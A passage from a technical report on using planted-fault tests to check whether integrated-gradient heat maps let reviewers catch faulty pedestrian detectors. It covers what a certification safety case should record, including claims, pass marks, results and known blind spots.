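With $q$ = 80 percent and $m$ = 5 percent, the total is 24 percent. Reducing $m$ to 1 percent takes five times as many trials per type and lowers the total only to about 21 percent. The developers would do better to test more types of fault, although they can't measure $q$ directly.

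Haufe and colleagues make the same point about all tests with known answers, which they say provide only "partial validation" because nobody can cover every realistic situation. A second team could help by planting its own faults without telling the developers. If reviewers catch the developers' faults but miss the second team's, the original list was too narrow. Faults found in real detectors should also go on the list.

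### What the safety case should record

A planted-fault test could help an applicant meet EXP-17, EASA's objective on valid explanations, but only if a certifier can see exactly what the developers tested. Here is what SMIRK's developers might write after a successful test of the shadow fault:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reviewers who see these heat maps will reject at least 95 percent of detectors that depend on shadows |
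| Explainer and settings | Integrated gradients, with the program's version number, a grey baseline and 50 steps, applied to the confidence of the highest-scoring box |
| Measure and reason for it | Share of faulty detectors that blind reviewers accept, because the safety case relies on reviewers to reject them |
| Pass mark | No misses in 59 trials and a false alarm rate below 20 percent, both set before the test, with the calculation behind them |
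| Result | No misses in 59 faulty detectors and 4 false alarms in 59 sound ones, with the control group's results |
| Timing | 20 minutes per review, with no deadline in the car because the review takes place before release |
| Known blind spots | Missed candidate boxes, the anomaly detector, weak shadow faults, and all types of fault that nobody planted |

If a runtime monitor also used the heat maps, the timing entry would need to include the worst-case execution time on the car's own hardware. The monitor would also need its own claim and test, because a program that uses heat maps may miss different faults than an engineer does.

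The record is valid only for the explainer, settings and type of detector used in the test. A new baseline for integrated gradients can change every heat map, so the developers would have to repeat the test. The result can still hold if they retrain the same type of detector on similar data, because the test covered many separately trained detectors. The reviewers would still have to examine new heat maps for the retrained detector.
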